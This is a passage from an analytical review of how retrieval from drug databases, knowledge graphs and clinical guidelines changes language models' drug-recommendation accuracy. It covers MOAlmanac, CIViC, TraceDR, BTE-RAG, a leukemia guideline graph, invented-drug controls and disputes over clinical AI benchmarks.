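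Ordinary code protects more reliably. A program can compare each drug in the answer with the records it fetched and remove any that don't appear there. If it fetched no records, it can report that without calling the model, provided it has first confirmed that it recognized the names in the question. Chau (2026), in *Dana‑Farber Researchers Develop AI Assistant to Help Oncologists Navigate Precision Cancer Treatments*, writes that the Dana‑Farber system may still produce wrong answers when no approved therapy exists for a biomarker.

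Recall can't detect when a model names a drug for a question that has no correct drug. The reference list for such a question is empty, so recall is zero divided by zero. A test built entirely from known pairs of drugs and biomarkers doesn't contain such questions. Researchers have to add questions whose correct answer is "none" and report separately how often the model names a drug in response.

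### A newer model and a second cancer database

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a stronger model might need less help. Schimmelpfennig, Cody and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with GPT-5 in *CIViC MCP*. CIViC is a public database in which experts summarize published evidence on what a tumor's mutations mean for treatment. The researchers drew 100 combinations, each made up of a mutation or other tumor feature, a cancer and a drug. For each combination, GPT-5 stated whether the evidence supported each finding on a fixed list, such as "sensitive to the drug" or "resistant to it".

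| System | Accuracy | F1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.30 | 0.46 | 43 seconds |
| GPT agent browsing websites | 0.83 | 0.91 | 425 seconds |
| GPT-5 querying CIViC | 0.95 | 0.98 | 43 seconds |

GPT-5 alone missed 65 of the 108 supported findings, usually by answering that there was no evidence. The agent, which had to click through web pages, recovered most of what GPT-5 had missed but took ten times as long. Fixed queries did even better. The researchers wrote these in advance because Claude Sonnet 4 had often got the types and arguments wrong when it wrote its own.

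The size of the gap needs careful interpretation because CIViC supplied both the evidence and the correct answers. One of the combinations was high activity of the AREG gene in colorectal cancer treated with panitumumab. A model that answers "no evidence" here has failed to recall an entry in a specialized database, but it may still know that doctors use panitumumab for colorectal cancer. GPT-5's low score without the database is therefore poor evidence of how well it knows standard treatment.

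An answer that scores perfectly against the database can also include a drug that doctors can't prescribe. In the researchers' example, CIViC links a mutation in follicular lymphoma, a blood cancer, to tazemetostat. The link between the mutation and the drug's effect may be sound, but the drug is no longer on the market.

### Choosing from a hundred thousand products

*Traceable Drug Recommendation over Medical Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports the widest gap between prompted models and a graph-based system. Its system, TraceDR, uses a graph of 113,094 drugs and 30,026 diseases. A keyword search first compares the patient's disease and symptoms with each drug's entry and keeps the 50 closest matches. TraceDR then collects the facts directly linked to those drugs and to any the patient already takes. Finally, a neural network passes information along the links, giving more weight to entries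 that fit the patient, and returns five drugs with the supporting facts.

The researchers tested it on 4,200 invented patients. The three language models received an instruction and eight worked examples but no access to the graph:

| Method | Uses the graph | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| GLM-4-Plus | No | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.020 |
| Qwen-Max | No | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.028 |
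| DDxT, a trained neural network | No | 0.209 | 0.306 | 0.229 |
| Keyword search | Yes | 0.469 | 0.363 | 0.286 |
| Search by meaning | Yes | 0.511 | 0.385 | 0.314 |
| TraceDR | Yes | 0.572 | 0.484 | 0.361 |

The comparison changes both the model and its access to the graph. GPT-4 never saw the graph, while TraceDR chooses drugs with a separate network trained for this task. The comparison lacks a run in which GPT-4 chooses five drugs from the 50 found by the keyword search. Keyword search alone, with no training, closes more than three quarters of the gap between Qwen-Max and TraceDR, so most of the advantage comes from having the list of drugs to search.

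The names on that list are a large part of the problem. The entries come from Chinese drug leaflets and are products, such as "Shogaol Soft Capsules", so one ingredient can appear under many names. DrugCentral, by comparison, has fewer than 5,000 active ingredients. The test covers 100,186 products, each of which appears in the patient records 15.1 times on average, and there are 21,000 records:

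```
products per patient record = 100,186 × 15.1 / 21,000 = 72
```

A few of the 72 are drugs the patient already takes, and the rest are correct answers. The list has dozens of branded capsules and tablets, so a model that replied with a plain ingredient name could be medically right and still score zero. The paper doesn't describe a rule for matching ingredient names to branded products, and it gives no score by ingredient.

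The other results only suggest how much this matters. DDxT had no graph either, but it learned from patient records that contained the product names, and its F1 was eight times Qwen-Max's. However, three other drug recommendation methods scored no higher than 0.022, so exposure to the names isn't enough. Both Chinese language models beat GPT-4, which could reflect better knowledge of Chinese products or of Chinese medicine. Many of the 14,023 diseases are also rare, and the models may not know the treatments. Naming probably explains a good deal of the gap, but measuring how much would require converting both lists to ingredients and scoring them again. Until then, an F1 below 0.03 doesn't show that language models can't recommend drugs, although the paper draws roughly that conclusion.

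TraceDR's F1 is lower than both its recall and its precision, which is impossible for a single answer but happens here because the researchers averaged each score over patients. With five suggestions, precision can't exceed 0.20 for a patient who has only one right product, and recall can't exceed 0.05 for a patient who has 100. F1 is low for both patients, because of low precision for the first and low recall for the second. The formula that gave the implied recall for MOAlmanac would give 0.29 for TraceDR, about half the true figure, so the MOAlmanac estimates may also be far off.

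TraceDR loses more drugs in its search than in its ranking. The researchers report that the first search missed relevant drugs in 30.6 per cent of cases and that the final five missed them in 42.8 per cent. The second figure is exactly one minus the average recall, so both appear to be average shares of the right drugs:

```
found by the first search  = 1 − 0.306     = 0.694
of those, in the final five = 0.572 / 0.694 = 0.82
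```

A better network could recover at most the 12 points lost in ranking, and the other 31 depend on the search. These losses don't include gaps in the graph, because the researchers also took the right answers from the graph. They started with the drugs listed there for each disease and removed those that interact with the patient's other medicines.

The system still suggested some interacting drugs. Its interaction rate was 2.8 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for the language models and 4.3 per cent for keyword search. A program could have removed every interaction recorded in the graph from the system's suggestions, as the researchers did when they made the reference list.

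Seeing the evidence helps a reader catch doubtful suggestions. For a pregnant woman with soft tissue rheumatism, TraceDR recommended the shogaol capsules and ranked a ginseng product below its top five because the graph lists pregnancy as a reason not to take it. But the evidence for the capsules is that they treat rheumatoid arthritis, a different disease, and it doesn't mention pregnancy. A doctor would want to know whether anyone has tested the capsules in pregnant women or the leaflet just omits the subject.

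### One drug, found through its mechanism

The gain was much smaller when Joy and Su tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini with and without a graph. Their system, BTE-RAG, queries BioThings Explorer, a service that combines 61 biomedical sources into one graph. They took the correct answers from DrugMechDB, a separate database that traces, step by step, how each drug acts on a disease.

Each of the 842 drug questions asked for a drug that treats a given disease by acting on a given biological process. For each question, the program fetched chemicals linked to the disease and chemicals linked to the process, and turned every link into a short sentence. The researchers scored each answer by its similarity to the correct drug, where 1 means identical.

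For roughly the 600 lowest-scoring questions, the results were almost the same with and without the graph. The graph helped only at the top of the range, where the number of GPT-4o answers with a similarity of at least 0.90 rose from 129 to 144. That is 12 per cent more close matches, but their share of all questions rose by only 1.8 points, from 15.3 to 17.1 per cent. The margin of error for this gain is about 3.5 points if the two runs are treated as unrelated, and would still be 2.5 points if the correlation between them were 0.5. Unless the runs agreed on nearly every question, the gain could be due to chance.

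The scoring makes it hard to tell how often the answers were suitable drugs. Each question has only one accepted answer, although several drugs may treat the disease through the same process. A good alternative counts as wrong unless its name resembles the expected one. The questions also came with standard codes for the disease and the process, so the test did not require entity linking, which is the step of matching names in a question to entries in the database.

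The small gain shrank when Joy and Su dropped the 10 to 20 per cent of evidence sentences least similar to the question, and it almost disappeared when they cut more than 40 per cent. They suggest that these questions draw on facts scattered across the graph. Another, simpler explanation may be that the right drug should appear in both sets of links, so a cut that removes it from either set hides the overlap. A program could shorten the evidence without that risk by finding the drugs common to both sets before the model sees anything.

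The same system did much better on questions about genes. When asked which gene matters most to how a drug treats a disease, GPT-4o mini improved from 51 to 75.8 per cent and GPT-4o from 69.8 to 78.6 per cent. Genes have standard symbols, so the researchers could require exact matches. Removing the least relevant tenth of the sentences did not lower scores on these questions.

Some answers got worse despite this large gain. The graph corrected 119 of GPT-4o's wrong answers on the 798 gene questions, but the number of right answers rose by only about 70, so roughly 49 right answers must have become wrong. For GPT-4o mini, which had more room to improve, the graph corrected 245 answers and made about 47 right answers wrong.

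### A leukemia guideline in four forms

A graph can also represent the order of decisions in a treatment guideline. Xu, Dumontier and Sun, in *Using Clinical Guidelines, domain ontology, and LLMs for Personalized Leukemia Treatment Recommendations* (2025), tested this on acute lymphoblastic leukemia, a fast-growing blood cancer whose treatment depends on its genetic subtype, the patient's age and the response to earlier drugs. They gave three models the same prompt template with four kinds of help:

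- **No guideline.** The prompt tells the model to extract features such as age and subtype and to follow a treatment pathway.
- **Text retrieval.** A program fetches passages from the guideline as plain text, which loses the layout of its tables and flowcharts.
- **Step-by-step reasoning.** The model receives text that preserves the tables and flowcharts, and works through symptoms, risk, treatment stage and recommendation in turn.
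- **Guideline graph.** Each decision or treatment is an entry in a graph, and the links carry the conditions for moving from one to the next.

Treatment completeness, the share of required steps that the answer includes, is the measure closest to recall. These steps include follow-up as well as drugs.

| Model | No guideline | Text retrieval | Step-by-step reasoning | Guideline graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
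| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.268 | 0.365 | 0.553 | 0.621 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.448 | 0.525 | 0.613 | 0.661 |
| GPT-4 | 0.462 | 0.541 | 0.628 | 0.685 |

The order is the same for all three models. GPT-3.5 Turbo left out fewer steps with the graph than GPT-4 did with plain text, so the form of the guideline mattered more here than the choice between those two models. Even the best combination of model and guideline form missed almost a third of the required steps.

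The table can't show how much of the gain comes from structure, because the step-by-step version changed both the format of the guideline and the way the model reasoned, and nobody tested the two changes separately. A language model also produced the first version of the graph, which the researchers then checked by hand against the original guideline, correcting misreadings. An unchecked graph might have done worse.

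The test also favors the graph. The researchers took treatment paths from it, had GPT-4o write a patient description to fit each path, and used the same paths to generate the correct answers. Real records rarely fit a guideline so closely. One description, for example, begins with a 34-year-old man whose tumor has the BCR::ABL1 fusion, a genetic change that determines which branch of the guideline applies.

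There were only 20 such patients. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.11. Chance would be unlikely to explain GPT-4's overall gain of 0.223, but it could easily explain the last step, from 0.628 to 0.685. Agreement between the three models adds little reassurance, since they were all tested on the same patients.

Like recall, treatment completeness ignores unnecessary treatments. A second measure, guideline adherence, penalizes them leniently. A key term scores 0 if the answer omits it, but still scores 0.5 if the answer includes it unnecessarily. GPT-4 improved from 0.475 to 0.662 on this measure. Xu and colleagues don't report precision for individual drugs, which a doctor would need to judge how many of the suggested treatments to strike out.

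### The results side by side

The rows below use different measures, so their gains can't be compared directly. The last column shows where the source had a built-in advantage. DrugKLM's figures come from the earlier comparison of prompts. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Task | Model and date of study | Source | Recall or nearest measure | Precision | Did the source supply the reference list? |
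|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs for a biomarker, preprint | GPT-4o, 2025 | MOAlmanac | Accuracy: 54–69% alone, 73–85% with text, 91–99% with records | 49.0% with text, 79.9% with records | Probably |
| The same task, Jun and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2026 | MOAlmanac | Accuracy with the source: up to 95% on synthetic queries, 93% on oncologists' queries | – | Probably, for synthetic queries |
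| Evidence on cancer drugs, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | GPT-5, 2026 | CIViC | F1: 0.46 alone, 0.98 with the source | – | Yes |
| Five products for a patient, *Traceable Drug Recommendation over Medical Knowledge Graphs* | GPT-4, GLM-4-Plus and Qwen-Max against TraceDR, 2025 | Graph of Chinese drug leaflets | Recall: 1.0–2.7% for the prompted models, 57.2% for TraceDR | 4.1–6.2% for the prompted models, 48.4% for TraceDR | Yes |
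| One drug for a disease and a process, Joy and Su | GPT-4o, 2025 | BioThings Explorer | Close matches: 15.3% alone, 17.1% with the source | – | No, a separate database did |
| Leukemia treatment steps, Xu and colleagues | GPT-4, 2025 | Treatment guideline | Steps included: 46.2% alone, 54.1% with text, 68.5% with the graph | – | Yes |
| Known uses of drugs, DrugKLM | GPT-4, 2026 | PrimeKG | Recall: 14.2% with one prompt, 60.3% with two steps, 81.1% with graph models added | – | No, but the graph may contain many of the same uses |

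## Checking whether the model already knew the answer

A source can raise a model's score only on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong. The gains described so far range from about 2 to 65 points, probably in part because some models already knew more of the answers than others. To check this, researchers can first ask every question without the source, group the questions by how well the model does, and then compare each group's scores with and without the source.

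### Known, inferable or lacking

A fact counts as known if the model gives the right answer in most of several attempts. It counts as inferable if the model hasn't stored it but can work it out, for instance from the drug's name. Otherwise it counts as missing, whether it is absent from the weights or the model just can't produce it.

One attempt per question isn't enough to tell whether a model knows the answer. If a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right, it will get about 50 wrong the first time. If researchers ask those 50 again without help, it will get about 25 right. If they had added a database before the second attempt, they would have credited it with a 50-point gain on "unknown" facts. To avoid this, researchers can sort the questions into known and unknown using one set of runs, then measure the gain on fresh runs with and without the database.

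An answer the model inferred from a drug's name looks just like one it remembered. One way to tell them apart is to invent a drug name with the same ending as the real one. If the model gives the invented drug the same use, the ending alone is enough to produce the answer.

Because a model can recognise drugs that it wouldn't list, researchers should sort with the kind of question that doctors will ask.

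### A public graph and an invented one

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, ran this control on four OpenAI models. They first used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and took the facts from PrimeKG.

The four models received facts from the graph in two ways. In one, a simple search found the graph entries closest in meaning to the question and added the facts directly linked to them. In the other, GPT-4.1 acted as an agent that matched names in the question to graph entries and wrote Cypher queries, retrying up to twice if a query failed or returned nothing. All four models used the same agent, so a weak model didn't lose points for writing bad queries.

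They then built a second graph of invented drugs, diseases and symptoms, which no model can have read about, and wrote questions with four options from it. The figures are percentages of right answers:

| Model | MedQA, alone | MedQA, simple search | MedQA, agent | Invented facts, alone | Invented facts, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 100 |
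| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 21.3 | 100 |

The largest change in MedQA accuracy with PrimeKG was a drop of 3.4 points. The scores are consistent with 150 questions per model, so this drop would be five questions. In an eight-question pilot, the graph had seemed to help weak models by as much as 25 points (two questions) and hurt strong ones by 12.5 points (one question), but this pattern did not appear in the full test.

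On the invented facts, all four models did about as well as guessing without the graph and almost perfectly with it. A third test put 24 textbook treatments and 80 invented facts in one graph. Without the graph, the models answered every textbook question correctly, but only 22.5 to 32.5 per cent of the questions about invented facts. With the graph, they answered every question correctly, so it improved only their answers about the invented facts.

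A fixed query with no language model also scored 100 per cent on both kinds. If users always ask the same kind of question, such as which drug treats a given disease, a plain lookup may be enough.

The facts didn't have to come from a graph either. In a further test, the answers to 80 questions about invented drugs appeared only in written descriptions. The models scored 20 per cent without a description and 100 per cent when the prompt contained the right one. Extracting the facts into a graph first also gave 100 per cent, with the advantage that the language model had to run only 40 times instead of 80.

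### Guessing a drug's use from its name

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also tested the models on 13 real drugs that the FDA approved in 2026, after most of the models had finished training. The models had to pick the drug for a given condition, with other recent drugs as the wrong options. They scored about 84 per cent without being given any source.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru attribute this mainly to the drugs' names. The ending "-trelvir" suggests COVID-19, for example, and "-drostat" suggests high blood pressure. One drug for Menkes disease, a disorder of copper metabolism, has copper in its name. But nothing in the name "pivekimab sunirine" points to the rare blood cancer the drug treats. The models picked it in only 1 of 12 attempts, while a lookup in the graph found it.

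Drug names can't be the whole explanation, though. The models chose tividenofusp alfa for Hunter syndrome about 83 per cent of the time and navepegritide for achondroplasia about half the time, although neither name reveals the disease. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru count these as inferences too. But companies test drugs for years before approval, so the models' training data may have included reports of the trials. The models could also have ruled out other options whose names suggested different diseases.

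In this test, the model could see the drug's name and only had to match it to the condition. Guessing from names is little help when the model has to list the drugs itself. If a doctor asks which drugs treat COVID-19, the model can't list a new drug whose name it has never come across, even if the name's ending would have hinted at its use.

### How far the general claim holds

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that grounding helps only with facts that were not in a model's training data and that it cannot infer, and that the facts in public graphs are therefore redundant. Much of their evidence follows from how they designed the test. They chose the 24 textbook facts because the models reliably get them right, which left no room for improvement. They also put every invented answer in the graph, so any working search would find it. The test shows that the system can fetch a fact and that a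 model can use it. As they acknowledge, it includes no facts between these two kinds, such as ones that a model gets right half the time.

Those in-between facts matter because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it, as Calderon and colleagues found with frontier models. A public source could help the model produce such facts.

Public graphs have helped in other tests, including tests by Du and colleagues with PrimeKG and by Bellucci and colleagues with SPOKE. Du and colleagues took both questions and evidence from the same graph, but Mandarapu and Kunkunuru did the same with their invented drugs.

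Another possible explanation for the MedQA result is that PrimeKG lacked the facts needed to answer the questions. The agent's queries returned something for 82 per cent of them, but those facts could be true and still not settle the answer, because many exam questions depend on a diagnosis or on what to do next. The paper doesn't report how often the graph contained the deciding fact, so the result doesn't show whether the models already knew the facts or the graph lacked them.

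Both researchers work at samyama.ai, and they ran the experiments on its graph engine, samyama-graph. The conclusion that graphs help with private data favors the company's product, but the researchers also published their code and the disappointing MedQA result.

Grounding can't improve answers that a model already gets right every time, and those now make up nearly all answers on MedQA. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence scored 100 per cent in September 2026.

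### No gain on an exam, more drugs on a list

A graph that adds nothing on MedQA can still add drugs to an open list. Suppose that ten drugs suit a condition and the graph contains eight of them:

| Drugs | Picked from options | Named in a list | In the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 common drugs | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 less common drugs | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 drugs the model never stored | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the exam covers only common drugs, the model scores 100 per cent with or without the graph. On an open list, the model alone has a recall of 0.50. Adding the graph's drugs to the model's own raises recall to 0.90, because the graph supplies four drugs that the model left out.

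A multiple-choice control would have predicted a smaller gain. The model can pick eight of the ten drugs from options, so the control would count those eight as known and leave only two for the graph to add. But the graph also adds two drugs that the model can pick from options but doesn't list on its own. Some of the 238 known indications that DrugKLM's graph models added to those a good prompt had found may be of this kind.

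The gap between the two formats also appears outside drug questions. In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a test on hospital discharge notes, all 23 models scored lower on open questions about the notes' content than on multiple-choice versions, but their ranking stayed similar. A multiple-choice test may therefore show which model is better without showing how much the models leave out.

### Clinical products against general models

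Most doctors who use retrieval do so through a finished product, such as OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI. OpenEvidence searches the medical literature and answers from what it finds, and UpToDate Expert AI is the chatbot of a long-established medical reference work. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reported that three general models beat both products on MedQA and on HealthBench, an OpenAI test that scores written answers against criteria set by doctors.

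The journal Nature Medicine published a revised version in June 2026, with newer models and a third test. This used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had put to its internal version of GPT. Twelve doctors rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, gives the scores:

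| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Clinicians' questions (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

The general models did better than the two products on every test, though the smallest gap on MedQA, between Claude and OpenEvidence, was only three questions out of 500. On the clinicians' questions, the two products did about as well as the AI summary above Google's search results.

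Vishwanath and colleagues added the third test because of the reviewers' comments, which are in the journal's *Peer Review File*. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, that the only grader was an OpenAI model, and that another OpenAI model had scored highest. The reviewers also suspected that the general models had seen the two public tests in training. In response, the researchers replaced the single grader with a panel of the same three models they were testing and added the clinicians' questions, which had never been public. After a second round of comments, they agreed to treat the doctors' ratings as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

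Another objection was that the researchers typed questions into the two products' websites but used programming interfaces for the general models, which could affect the length and form of the answers. The researchers replied that the products offered no such interface. They also chose not to put all the answers into one format, because layout affects how useful an answer is to a doctor.

The doctors' ratings of individual answers agreed only weakly, scoring 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were by a single point, though, and all twelve doctors rated the general models above the two products overall.

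The reviewers also asked for an analysis of safety. The rates of harmful content and made-up statements did not differ significantly between systems, but UpToDate declined to answer 19 per cent of the questions, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for the general models. The researchers also sorted the doctors' notes on low-scoring answers and counted 55 cases of incomplete content, 33 of missing safety information and 20 of factual error. The counts are rough because the notes were optional and one note could count more than once, but they suggest that omissions were more common than factual errors.

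Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also could not reproduce the published HealthBench score of 88 on the full test. GPT-5.2 scored 46.5 there but 90.9 on an easier subset called Consensus, so they conclude that the published figure comes from that subset. They found that the ideal answers supplied with HealthBench score only about 82 on Consensus. If GPT-5.2 can outscore those answers, differences near the top of this scale may have little to do with medical quality.

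OpenEvidence publicly attacked the study, arguing that the general models had seen the test questions and that HealthBench rewards style, according to Kucharski in *Benchmark bickering*. It cited one answer that lost 20 per cent for lacking a particular email header. Spichak, in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that the company also demanded a retraction, alleging that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and been refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the researchers stand by the study and had disclosed their interests as the rules require. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and the researchers have released only some of the clinicians' questions.

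The objection about contaminated tests is reasonable, but OpenEvidence has relied on such tests itself. Kucharski points out that it had earlier promoted its perfect score on the US licensing exam. Its perfect MedQA score came three months after the dispute began.

A second comparison gave the opposite result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence users. Each system's score is the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 scored −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1.

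OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2 per cent of the doctors it contacted completed it. Brevity may also have lowered GPT-5.5's results, since doctors tended to prefer longer answers and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter one in 83 per cent of its comparisons. But OpenEvidence also came first on a sample of HealthBench questions, with a smaller lead of 14.1 points for accuracy.

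The choice of questions may explain part of the conflict. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), Oermann describes the NYU questions as short and the OpenEvidence ones as far longer. Each set came from people who had already chosen that kind of tool. Palmer also reports new results from the NOHARM test by Wu and colleagues, in which four clinical products made severe errors in 2.9 to 5.4 per cent of cases, compared with 8.9 to 24.6 per cent for general models. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), OpenEvidence led ten systems on real-world cases but not on standardized ones.

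None of these results shows what retrieval contributes, because the products differ from the general models in their underlying model, training, instructions and sources as well as in their search. In both head-to-head studies, the general models could also search the web, so the studies compared different ways of finding and using information. Checking citations doesn't show what retrieval contributes either. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked 4,979 of OpenEvidence's references and confirmed none as invented, but did not test whether the references supported the answers.

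Isolating the effect of retrieval would require running OpenEvidence with its search switched off, which only the company can do. Kim and colleagues ran this kind of test on GPT-4o and Llama.

### A list no public model has seen

A model most clearly needs a source when the data are private, because it can neither remember nor infer them. In *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models to Recommend Head and Neck Cancer*, described earlier, GPT-4's recall rose from zero to 100 per cent once it had the list of trials at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center.

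These scores are calculated per patient, not per trial. A patient counted as missed only if the doctors recommended a trial and GPT-4 recommended none. The definitions don't cover patients for whom GPT-4 and the doctors chose different trials, so perfect recall doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 found every right trial. The precision of 63 per cent means that the doctors had recommended no trial for 37 per cent of the patients for whom GPT-4 suggested one. Precision was 72.7 per cent for head and neck cancers but 33.3 per cent for thyroid cancers.

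Besides adding retrieval, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4 on 1,120 examples describing the hospital's 56 trials, which could have taught it some of the details. The information had to come from the hospital, whether GPT-4 got it through retrieval or fine-tuning.

Hospitals hold similar facts about drugs, such as which ones the pharmacy stocks and which antibiotics no longer work against local bacteria. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that hospitals develop their own models with such data and use general models for less sensitive tasks.

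### When to add a source

A developer can decide whether to ground a type of question by testing a sample with and without the source:

```
drugs gained = drugs missed alone × share of these that the source restores
drugs lost   = drugs named alone  × share of these that the model then drops
```

Suppose a hospital draws up a reference list of 200 pairs of a condition and a suitable drug, without using the database it wants to test. With a plain prompt, the model names 120 of the drugs, and with a better prompt it names 150. The hospital should credit the database only with what it adds to the 150. The database contains 35 of the 50 missing drugs, and the model names 28 of those when text from the database is added to the prompt, which is 56 per cent of the missing drugs. With the added text, the model also omits 6 of the 150 drugs it had named before, or 4 per cent.

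```
recall alone       = 150 / 200            = 0.75
recall with source = (150 + 28 − 6) / 200 = 0.86
```

Grounding is worthwhile here, provided that precision holds up. Now suppose that the hospital asks only for the first-choice drug for 200 common conditions, and the model gets 196 right. At the same rates, the source restores about 2 of the 4 missing drugs and the model drops about 8 of the others, so recall falls from 0.98 to 0.95. The break-even point depends on the share of drugs that the model misses alone:

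```
missed × 0.56 > (1 − missed) × 0.04
missed        > 0.04 / 0.60 = 0.067
```

At these rates, the source raises recall only if the model misses more than about 7 per cent of the drugs without it. The developer has to measure the rates again whenever the model or the source changes.

The threshold disappears if ordinary code adds the source's entries to the finished answer, because the model never reads them and so they can't cause it to drop anything. For a list of treatments, this can add unsuitable drugs that someone has to check. For contraindications, the main drawback is false alarms, so the lookup is worth running even when the model misses very few.
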